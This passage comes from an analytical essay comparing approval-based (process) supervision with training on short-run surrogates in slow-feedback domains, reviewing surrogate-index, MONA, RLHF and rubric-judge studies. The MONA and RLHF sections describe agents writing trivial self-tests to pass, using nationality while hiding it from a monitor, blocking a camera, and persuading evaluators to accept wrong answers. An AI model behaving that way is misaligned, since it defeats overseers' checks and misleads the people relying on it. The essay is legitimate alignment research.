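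$$5 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.2 = 2.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random once the analyst has adjusted for background characteristics. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. The relationship between the early measures and the long-run outcome must also be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Using several measures makes Prentice's criterion more plausible, because a treatment may work in several ways. For example, if smaller classes also improved pupils' social skills, two test scores could miss part of the benefit.

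Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, where staff encouraged people to take any job they could find, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers held back Riverside's long-run results and tried to predict them, using data from three other places to learn how early results relate to later ones. They also tried a naive method, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

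| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The naive estimate was far too high with three to twelve quarters of data, because the early gain in employment later faded. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect, seven and a half years before the nine-year results were complete. Its standard error was 35% smaller than the direct estimate's, because predicted outcomes vary less than real ones.

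But with one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3, so it looked precise and was badly wrong. The researchers needed the nine-year results to find out that six quarters were enough. They also used those results to test the assumptions. Prentice's criterion clearly failed with one quarter of data and roughly held with six, but comparability still failed with six. When Athey and colleagues dropped Prentice's criterion and kept the other assumptions, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, too wide a range to show whether the programme helped or harmed.

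Kallus and Mao (2020) say in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* that the strong conditions earlier researchers had assumed "almost always fail in practice". The GAIN result suggests that an index can still be useful when its assumptions hold only approximately. It may not need to get the size of an effect right, because if it understated every programme's benefits by the same proportion, the best programme would still rank first. Athey and colleagues recommend building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results, so others can use them on similar programmes.

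### Two weeks of data against two months

Netflix has tested whether a surrogate index leads to good decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 experiments on the company's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 altered versions in total. The researchers used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days, then compared decisions based on the predictions with those that the full 63 days of data would have supported.

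The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This sounds better than it is, because about 79% of the versions had no statistically significant effect over the full period, so a team that declared every version insignificant would have agreed 79% of the time. (The reported figures also don't quite fit together. The index found no significant effect for 86.5% of versions, which would limit agreement to 92.5%.)

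If Netflix had used the index to decide which versions to launch, 79% of the launched versions would also have shown a significant benefit over 63 days. They would have included 65% of all the versions that showed such a benefit, and none that proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed successes, but shortening each test from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. Under their assumptions, using a fast and fairly good measure is better than waiting for the true outcome.

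This is encouraging for a rival in a slow domain, but the test was easy. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the index already included part of the outcome it was meant to predict. All the experiments also involved the same kind of product change. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a newer Netflix metric. Netflix again chose similar experiments, evaluating the metric on 123 past tests that resembled those it planned to run. It then adopted the metric and has computed it for 257 tests.

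*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects were rarely good in the short run and bad in the long run, or the reverse. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the metric they ultimately cared about.

The exceptions involved content quality, pricing and games that push players too hard to spend. Facebook, for example, weakened the quality rules in its ranking for a random group of users, and the largest effects came from switching off the rules against clickbait and pages filled with adverts. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, so a system trained on one month of activity would have learned to show people clickbait. After two years, they were less active than other users.

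The experts may be generally optimistic partly because of which experiments they see. Companies usually stop an experiment early if its effects look very good or very bad, so the ones that run for years tend to have moderate effects. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

Chance can also make a surrogate look better than it is, because early and late effects are measured on the same people. If one group happens to have more enthusiastic users, both its early and late results will look good. Analysts can reshuffle users at random, so that no treatment has any real effect, and still find strong relationships between early and late results. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) shows that uncertainty in individual trial results can also bias evaluations in a surrogate's favour.

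A bad surrogate index can be hard to detect even when some true outcomes are available. Chen tested one on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. Its estimate was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. Comparing the index's estimate with one corrected using the available outcomes detected the problem in only 11% of trials. A developer whose first outcomes are years away can't run even this check on new decisions.

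### What optimisation adds

The researchers in these studies mostly used surrogates to judge existing treatments. Training uses a surrogate to search through many possible actions, which can make the surrogate's errors matter much more.

In the simplest case, each option has a score $S$ on the short-run measure and a true value $Y$. Suppose that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that they follow a joint normal distribution, and that their correlation is $r$. An option with score $s$ then has an expected true value of $rs$. If $m_n$ is the expected highest score among $n$ independent options, picking the top scorer gives

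$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{chosen}}] = r\,m_n$$

With 100 options, $m_n$ is about 2.5, so choosing the top scorer on a perfect measure would give an option about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. If the measure had a correlation of 0.5 with the long-run outcome, the top scorer would look just as good but be only about 1.25 standard deviations better than average.

That is still much better than picking at random. By this formula, any positive correlation helps, and the gain grows with the number of options considered. But searching more options makes up for a weak measure only slowly. With a correlation of 0.5, the rival would have to search about two million options to do as well as a perfect measure does with 100.

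The formula also shows how the slow-domain argument could work. Suppose approval has a correlation of 0.4 with true value and both systems choose among 100 options. The process-supervised system gains about 1.0, which is 1.5 less than a rival using true outcomes but only 0.25 less than a rival using the measure with a correlation of 0.5. This smaller gap grows with the number of options, reaching about 0.5 with a million, so small differences in quality between two proxies matter more when developers optimise harder.

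A trained system can do much worse than the formula predicts, because it may find options for which the old correlation doesn't hold. Suppose one business plan in 1,000 discounts so deeply that customers place next year's orders early. Such a plan scores 6 on first-quarter sales but has a true value of −2. The other plans follow the formula with a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the expected true value of the plan with the highest first-quarter sales.

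| Plans considered | Perfect measure, no discount plans | Correlation of 0.5, no discount plans | Correlation of 0.5, with discount plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −0.67 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | −2.00 |

Considering more plans helps at first, but choosing from 1,000 gives worse results than picking at random. The discount plans are so rare that they lower the overall correlation only from 0.50 to 0.48. A sample of 100 past plans would probably contain none of them, so the firm could validate its measure carefully and still have no warning.

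Training can find such plans sooner than random sampling would, because once the adviser earns a high reward for a moderate discount, reinforcement learning makes larger discounts more likely.

People exploit measures too when they have a target to meet. One participant in the workshop described "metric gaming", in which a team notices that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days, and then sends users a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise 7-day engagement without creating the interest that made it a predictor of 60-day engagement. Athey and colleagues give a similar example in which an index learned from informative advertisements is applied to clickbait. They suggest measuring time spent on the website as well as clicks. This should reduce the bias, but a strongly optimised system may find a way to raise both measures without selling anything.

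There is little direct evidence on how far this happens when an algorithm learns from a surrogate index. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which a policy learned from an index produced similar results to one learned from true long-run outcomes. But the comparison had low statistical power, so it could have missed an important difference.

### Where the rival keeps an advantage

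A rival that uses short-run measures is strongest when the early result is part of the long-run outcome or leads directly to it. For example, a viewer who watches a lot in the first two weeks will probably watch a lot over two months. If the rival also has many finished experiments on similar changes, and keeps its adviser's proposals close to the changes already tested, it can probably learn much of what it would have learned from the true outcomes. A process-supervised system could then still be clearly worse than the rival's.

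The rival has much less of an advantage when its adviser proposes new kinds of action. It relies on a correlation between short-run measures and long-run outcomes that comes from past actions, which people often took for reasons unrelated to the measure. A company that has only opened ordinary shops can't learn from its records whether first-quarter sales predict the success of a very different business. The rival could limit its adviser to familiar plans, but it would then lose the surprising strategies that make outcome-based training attractive.

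Good surrogates are often slow. The job-training index needed six quarters of data, or 18 months, so a 90-day training run would end before the first results arrived, and even ten years would allow only six rounds. A developer who couldn't wait that long would have to use something like the one-quarter index, which gave an estimate of 1.1 points when the real effect was 6.4. Disease-free survival in colorectal cancer is a far better surrogate than tumour shrinkage, but it can take years to measure. Developers who train on surrogates therefore often have to choose between a measure that tracks the outcome well and one that arrives soon enough for many rounds of training.

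A surrogate can also be hard to keep valid. As the adviser changes what the firm does, the old data become less relevant, and the firm has to check the measure against new long-run results. Netflix can do this in about two months. For a pension reform whose effects take thirty years to appear, the check would come long after the developer had retired the system. The rival would therefore be optimising a measure nobody had tested on the policies it was recommending.

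## Whether approval or a short-run measure holds up better under training

The slow-domain argument requires approval to be not much worse as a training signal than the short-run measures a rival would use, even after a system has had a long time to learn how to raise its score. If overseers' judgments of plans were even less reliable than an untested measure, a firm might reasonably train on the measure.

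The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, who trained agents with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards.

### Tests that the agent wrote for itself

In the coding experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to solve it. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests on whether each one was valid and had the right answer, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the ten tests it passed.

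Across ten runs with different random seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the training reward than MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests. After about 500 training steps, one ordinary reinforcement learning agent, asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order. It then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, which passed all ten tests. The MONA agent sorted the list. Both agents tried strategies for gaming the tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them.

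The quality of the approval contributed little to MONA's success here. Under the grading instructions, ten copies of one correct test would earn full marks, so approval gave the agent almost no reason to write varied tests. It probably wrote them because the model already tended to. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that approval can teach a useful habit, though it is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can destroy one.

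The researchers also told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They believe this subtly affected what it tried during training.

### Loan decisions that should ignore nationality

In the second experiment, the same model handled invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model received a reward of 1 for matching the recorded answer and −1 otherwise.

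In the generated data, the applicant's cash flow agreed with the recorded answer 70% of the time and nationality 100%. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore get an average score of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could reach 1. Over five runs, MONA got roughly the best score possible without nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, although the monitor found almost no mention of nationality in either agent's text.

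The researchers changed only the nationality in the application to check whether it caused the decisions. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

Approval contributed little here too. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The MONA agent was protected because rewards for loan decisions never reached the rewriting step. A rival trained on an early measurement would lack that protection if it passed reward back to earlier steps, but it could instead use the measurement as a myopic reward.

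### How noise and horizon interact on the grid

The researchers varied the quality of approval directly in only one of the three environments, the camera gridworld. The agent moves on a four-by-four grid and earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 for every step. The researchers intend the agent to push in only one block, and a camera ends the episode when it does. If the agent obstructs the camera's view, it can push in both. The second block increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so an agent that maximises total reward will cheat whenever it can.

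For approval, the researchers calculated how valuable each position would be to an agent that did the task properly, then added random noise. They compared agents with different optimisation horizons, from a single step (fully myopic) upwards. The agents behaved in three ways:

| Approval | Short horizon | Intermediate horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Does the task properly | Increasingly likely to cheat | Cheats |
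| Noisy | Often fails | Can do the task properly | Cheats |

The size of the rewards may explain this. Moving one step closer to finishing raises a position's true value by only about 0.01, so even modest noise can make a wrong move look better than the right one. An agent that looks several steps ahead can also count the much larger real reward of 1 for pushing in a block. If it looks far enough ahead to include blocking the camera and pushing in both blocks, that reward favours cheating.

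The researchers also tested an agent that received no approval. On this grid, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task but avoided cheating better than an agent with very noisy approval, so a very poor overseer was worse for safety than none. A developer in a slow domain would have trouble telling how noisy its overseers were, and could easily choose a horizon suited to less noisy ones.

Other variations were more encouraging. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could look further ahead before they began to cheat. In another test, MONA trained a neural network that had always cheated to do the task properly. MONA can therefore remove learned cheating as well as avoid reinforcing it, at least when approval is accurate.

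### How far the experiments carry over

Farquhar and colleagues built these environments so that cheating was possible and profitable. They also built an auction game, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders sometimes tried this but always went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup, but the result still shows that ordinary reinforcement learning does not find every profitable hack.

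None of the environments has a real delay, and the coding agent could rewrite the measure used to grade it. First-quarter sales are harder to manipulate than a test the agent writes itself, especially if someone else keeps the accounts. A rival with an independent short-run measure might therefore do much better than the ordinary agents did here. The researchers advise against using MONA on current systems.

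More recent evidence adds little about realistic tasks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent researcher's follow-up, confirmed the contrast on the grid using data the original team had released. Ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while MONA did it as intended in 99.9% and never cheated. These figures don't come from a full new training run, so they aren't an independent replication.

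Heath then replaced the perfect approval with scores from two small classifiers, one predicting whether the agent would behave as intended and the other whether it would cheat. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the runs used a single random seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. With longer training, the agent might have become competent again, cheated again, or both.

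The classifiers also had the advantage of learning from examples in which somebody already knew whether the agent had cheated. Overseers in a slow domain would lack this advantage. For a factory adviser, the examples would have to come from old projects, and a reviewer would have to recognise the cheating in them.

### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways the overseer in MONA can arrive at a score, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They differ in how much the score depends on what the agent achieves. The last column of the table applies the list to tasks whose outcomes take years.

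| How the overseer sets approval | Main drawback | When outcomes take years |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task alone | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out | Possible |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Rejects steps whose value the overseer cannot see | Possible |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack | Possible, but slower |
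| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack | Only in a simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator | Only with a good simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning | Gives up all of MONA's protection | Not possible within the training run |

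A cautious overseer of the factory adviser would approve a site only if they themselves knew how to make it succeed. A less cautious overseer would ask how well the site would serve a competent adviser. Farquhar and colleagues used the less cautious approach in their main experiments.

A long delay rules out approval based on real outcomes, which is also the least safe kind. In a fast domain, a developer who wanted a more capable agent would always be tempted to let results influence the overseer's scores. In a slow domain, the final results arrive too late to use, so the developer gives up nothing by keeping approval independent of them. The developer would still be tempted to use early results, though. If the overseer waited for first-quarter sales before scoring the site, the agent would gain by choosing steps that make that quarter's sales look good.

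Stronger predictors also have problems with long delays. Traders in a prediction market on a factory's ten-year profits must wait ten years to be paid, so they have less reason to research the question carefully. A commissioned study avoids the wait for payment, but nobody will know for a long time whether the study was done well.

The loan task shows what can go wrong with simulated outcomes. In a further experiment, the researchers gave the rewritten application to a frozen model, which training never changed, let that model decide on the loan, and used its reward as the approval. Although the agent was still optimising only one step at a time, changing the applicant's nationality changed the final decisions, so the hacking had returned.

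The agent could not coordinate with its future self in this setup, but it could learn to influence the frozen model. Similarly, a factory adviser could learn to write recommendations that lead simulated managers to choose whatever the simulator overvalues. An overseer who only read the recommendation and judged whether it made sense would not create this incentive.

### Overseers who never find out whether they were right

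The strongest objection to relying on approval in slow domains is that overseers also need to see outcomes to improve their judgement. A surgeon who sees patients recover or get worse can learn which of her judgements to trust. A panel that approves factories may not learn for years that it is too optimistic about a certain kind of site. Its members will gain experience without necessarily becoming better calibrated, so their stated chances of success may not match how often projects succeed.

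Suppose a panel gives a certain kind of project a 70% chance of success, but only 55% succeed. The panel would need about 77 finished projects to have an 80% chance of detecting this error at the 5% significance level, by the standard formula. If it reviewed 20 such projects a year, it would have enough results in just under four years if each result arrived immediately, but in nearly nine if each took five years. By then, the firm could have trained several generations of advisers on the panel's mistaken estimates.

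If slow outcomes also make approval a worse guide to the true outcome, that could cancel the benefit that the slow-domain argument predicts. In the simplest selection model, a system's gain is proportional to the correlation between its training signal and the true outcome. If approval's correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.2, while outcome supervision has to replace true outcomes (a correlation of 1) with a short-run measure (0.5), both correlations fall by 0.5 and the gap between them stays at 0.3.

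The decline may be smaller because overseers can practise on old projects with known results, check the parts of a plan that give quick feedback, such as construction costs, and draw on knowledge from other fields. Using a short-run measure raises a similar problem, since checking that it still works requires long-run results. But the measure at least provides new information about the action itself, while the overseers may have only their opinion.

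The size of the decline probably depends on how much the adviser's proposals differ from what overseers have seen before. Practice judging old factories should help overseers judge new ones of the same kind, but it will help less if the adviser invents a different way to organise production. This is a problem for process supervision, because new kinds of plan are also where short-run measures are least reliable and approval would be most useful.

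### Answers that become more convincing without becoming more correct

An overseer's judgement can also get worse because training optimizes against it. When outcomes arrive quickly, a panel that falls for a persuasive but bad plan soon finds out and will be more suspicious of similar arguments. Without outcomes, it may keep rewarding them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two seven-billion-parameter language models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Some of the rewards came from models of human ratings. For programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

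People then judged the answers within three minutes, or ten minutes for programs. The table shows how much more often they accepted answers overall after training, and how often they accepted wrong answers before and after.

| Task | Rise in answers accepted (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
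| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely increased. Some answers used invented evidence, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators made more mistakes on programs from the trained model even though they spent slightly longer on them, so the added mistakes were not simply due to less effort.

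This experiment has serious problems, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model for questions was never given the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The model in training was given so little of each passage that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so training could improve only persuasiveness.

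When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did this for only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original experiment probably exaggerated the effect.

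The faulty setup resembles a slow domain in that a judge who has not read the passage, like a panel that knows little about how factories turn out, can reward only what sounds right. But Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the passages again cut short and withheld from the judge. The model's accuracy stayed close to random guessing, and they did not see the decline in true performance that would indicate reward hacking. A badly informed overseer may therefore teach a system very little, which would hurt competitiveness without making the system worse than before.

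Other evidence suggests that the problem is real, even if its size is uncertain. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating after training on human feedback. It also reports more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and technically true but misleading statements on a test about selling products, so approval and honesty can move in opposite directions.

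Deployed systems have had similar problems. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users so much that it became unreliable. Chandna and colleagues attribute failures in deployed systems to training on feedback from users, which they distinguish from ratings by annotators. A panel that examines a factory plan for a week should be harder to flatter than someone chatting with an assistant, but it will face more elaborate arguments.

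### Rubrics and AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI judges for tasks without checkable answers. In one common method, each question has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric for factory plans might include criteria for estimating local demand and accounting for competitors' reactions.

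*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score $J$ with a simple equation:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ instead of real quality. Averaging several judgements reduces only the noise. To measure the bias, the developer needs to find out the real quality independently, which may take years in a slow domain.

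Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three leading models to approximate the real quality of answers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weaker or a stronger AI judge providing the reward. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members marked as unmet.

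| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weaker judge often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied the required point, or were merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, in similar proportions. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

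Some problems remained even with the stronger judge. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed the answers without it preferred the original model. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including things, and the model had learned to include more. A factory adviser could similarly learn to mention every risk on a list without getting better at choosing sites.

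Mahmoud and colleagues also found a possible warning sign that requires no outside judge. They compared how likely the model was to write a given answer with and without the rubric in its context. The difference shrank as the model learned to follow the rubric unprompted, and it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving. In a slow domain, this could help a developer decide when to stop training, but only if the panel's standards are a good guide to the outcome.

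Several teams are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing faults in the rubric before training. Neither approach provides the missing data on long-run outcomes.

Judges in this research rate the quality of finished answers, not what a step will lead to years later. The training mostly rewards one response at a time, so myopic optimisation would not prevent the hacks described. The results are therefore stronger evidence about approval's weakness within a single step than about its value as a forecast.

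### Accuracy, cost and the harm from mistakes

None of these experiments compares a system trained on approval with one trained on an early measurement of the same long-run outcome, so the comparison below relies partly on argument.

A short-run measure is likely to be more accurate when the adviser makes familiar proposals and the early result is closely tied to the later one. First-quarter sales reflect what actually happened, including customer dislike of the product that a panel might never have guessed. Approval has a better chance with unfamiliar proposals, because an overseer can use reasons as well as past correlations. For example, a plan built on very deep discounts would look excellent judged by first-quarter sales, but a competent accountant could quickly reject it, unless training had taught the adviser to hide the discounts.

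Approval usually costs more than a short-run measure when the firm is acting and recording results anyway. If three experts each spend two hours on a recommendation at $100 an hour, each score costs $600 and 10,000 scores cost $6 million, while 10,000 sales figures may already be in the firm's database. An AI judge is much cheaper, but Mahmoud and colleagues note that their stronger judge cost substantially more to run than the weaker one, which is partly why developers still use weak judges. Approval can be far cheaper when the action itself is expensive. The firm would have to open a factory to observe its first-quarter sales, but three experts could assess the proposal for $600.

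A rival that runs ordinary reinforcement learning on early results can learn a long series of steps that raises the short-run measure for reasons nobody understands, and it may not discover the damage until the true outcomes arrive. Process supervision requires each step to look sensible to someone, which should rule out some of the worst plans. In a slow domain, though, a plan that looks sensible but is wrong can also stay in place until the outcomes arrive.

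Training on approval may also weaken the judgement that people would otherwise use to notice a mistake, because it gives the system a great deal of practice at persuading overseers to accept its plans. A system trained on first-quarter sales has had no direct incentive to persuade them, so they can still examine its plans fairly independently.

A firm can reduce this risk by keeping a second panel whose scores it never uses in training, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their three reference models. If the first panel's scores keep rising while the second panel's level off, the firm has reason to suspect reward hacking years before it knows the factories' profits. This check won't reveal mistakes that both panels make, and they may share many if neither has seen how such factories turn out.

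## Which domains have outcomes too slow to train on

In 2022, Ought listed tasks with and without outcome data. The list without data included long-range forecasting, policy, planning, AI alignment research and theoretical research. The list with plentiful data included online engagement, persuasion, predicting what will happen in the next 30 minutes, and "developing physical technologies", such as toxic molecules.

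Some of these tasks no longer belong entirely in the slow-outcome group. Ought contrasted 30-minute forecasts with 30-year ones, and developers have since covered part of the range between them by training on resolved questions, though nobody has shown that this works for 30-year forecasts. Theoretical research has both fast and slow outcomes. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but mathematicians may need decades to find out whether the theorem was important. Physical technologies also have both, because a laboratory can measure a molecule's toxicity to cells within days, while its effect on patients' survival takes years to establish. Policy and the most important parts of alignment research still have outcomes too slow to train on, as Ought said.

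### Five questions to ask about a domain

A domain is in the slow regime if true outcomes arrive too late, or too rarely, to train on and nothing else can replace them. Five questions help to decide whether this is so:

1. How long is the feedback delay compared with the time a developer spends on one model?
2. How many comparable decisions already have known outcomes?
3. Has anyone validated a short-run measure against the true outcome?
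4. Can a simulator reproduce the consequences faithfully?
5. How confidently can people attribute the outcome to the decision?

A domain is in the slow regime only if its outcomes take a long time to arrive and records, short-run measures and simulators all fail to substitute for them. These substitutes depend on being able to attribute outcomes to decisions. If outcomes had little to do with the recorded decisions, a system would learn very little from a thousand records about what to decide, and nobody could use them to validate a short-run measure or a simulator.

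In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a different list of what makes a task easy to train on. People must agree on what a good solution is, and a check must take only seconds, work on many solutions at once, track their quality closely and rank them. One of his examples of a hard case is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test. Wei's list is about checking a new answer. The five questions also cover what could stand in for that check, so the diet might still fall outside the slow regime if researchers have already finished long studies of similar diets.

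None of the questions has a natural cut-off. The number of cases needed, for example, depends on how much better the good decisions are. By the standard formula, about 80 cases, split evenly between two options, give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 80%, compared with the 3,120 hires needed to detect a rise to 55%.

### Choosing which drug to test

Drug development produces some outcomes quickly and others slowly. A laboratory can measure within days or weeks how strongly a molecule binds to its target and whether it harms cells, so AI developers can train on those results directly. Finding out what a drug does for patients takes much longer. Trials normally run in three phases, from small safety tests to large comparisons with existing treatments, and often take most of a decade, which is too long for a developer with a 90-day training run to wait.

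However, the company can draw on extensive records. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) covers 10,954 drug programmes between 2014 and 2023. It puts the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I at 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier. In *DeepImagine* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues counted 14,451 recent Phase II and Phase III trials with results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Of these, 50.45% missed their main goals. This nearly even split is convenient for training because a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

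Zheng and colleagues used these records to train Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, to predict the results of new trials. Their method starts from a similar past trial with a known result, then changes one feature at a time (the number of patients, the treatment, the outcome measured and the eligibility rules) until the description matches the new trial. After each change, the model predicts how the result would shift. They tested the method on 701 questions about whether one treatment would do significantly better than another, using only trials with no public results before the end of August 2025. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" answers.

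| Model and method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemma, trained to predict from the new trial's design alone | 54.8–56.9 |
| Gemma, trained to predict from one similar past trial in a single step | 60.2–63.2 |
| Gemma, trained on one change at a time, with seven past trials | 81.2 |
| GPT-5, no extra training, shown similar past trials | 72.4 |
| GPT-5, no extra training, one change at a time, with seven past trials | 80.8 |

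Past results were clearly useful, but the single-step versions of Gemma learned little from them. The comparison between 63.2 and 81.2 isn't quite fair, because the version that scored 81.2 averages predictions from seven past trials. Using seven past trials instead of one raised GPT-5's score by 4.6 points. GPT-5 also did almost as well as the trained Gemma without extra training, so the method may matter more than training on the records. Gemma learned partly from GPT-5, which invented many of the intermediate results because real trials seldom differ in only one feature.

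Simpler uses of the records have done less well. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turned 7,292 finished trials into 15,444 training questions. A small neural network trained on these questions predicted whether a treatment would beat its comparator in later trials with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 reached 73.7% without training on them. One possible reason is that the training trials are older. Only 8.8% of them began in 2020 or later, compared with 88.4% of the test trials.

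The results also show signs of the hindsight problem that affects other kinds of forecasting. Wang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on trials whose results came out after January 2025, although its training data ran to August 2025. It scored higher than both GPT-5 and the smaller o3-mini on four of six measures, but lower than both on four of six when the trials had no results before the end of August 2025. This is what one would expect if the model had remembered some results, though it isn't proof, because the two sets contain different questions.

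Disease-free survival is a good short-term surrogate for overall survival in colorectal cancer, but many other surrogates are poor. Many trials also have a surrogate as their stated goal, so a model trained on trial records to predict whether trials will meet their goals learns about survival only from the trials that measured it.

Simulators are the weakest substitute for drug trials. Laboratory tests and computer models can show that a molecule binds to its target, but drugs normally pass such tests before entering trials, and about half of the later trials still fail.

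Outcomes in drug trials, by contrast, are unusually easy to attribute. A trial assigns patients to treatments at random, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Zheng and colleagues extracted 57,000 comparisons between groups within the same trial, and few other domains have anything similar. But the trials cover only drugs that a company chose to test, so they provide less information about the kinds of molecule that companies reject.

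Choosing among drugs that resemble earlier ones is outside the slow regime, despite the long delay. A drug that works in an entirely new way has few comparable predecessors, and a surrogate that was valid for older treatments may not be valid for it, so choosing among such drugs is at least partly inside the regime. The company's ten molecules could easily include both kinds.

### National policy on a new technology

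Suppose a government asks an AI adviser whether to require licences for companies that sell a powerful new technology. The rules might take a year or two to come into force, and their effects on safety and economic growth could take a decade or more to appear. Developers would replace the adviser many times before then.

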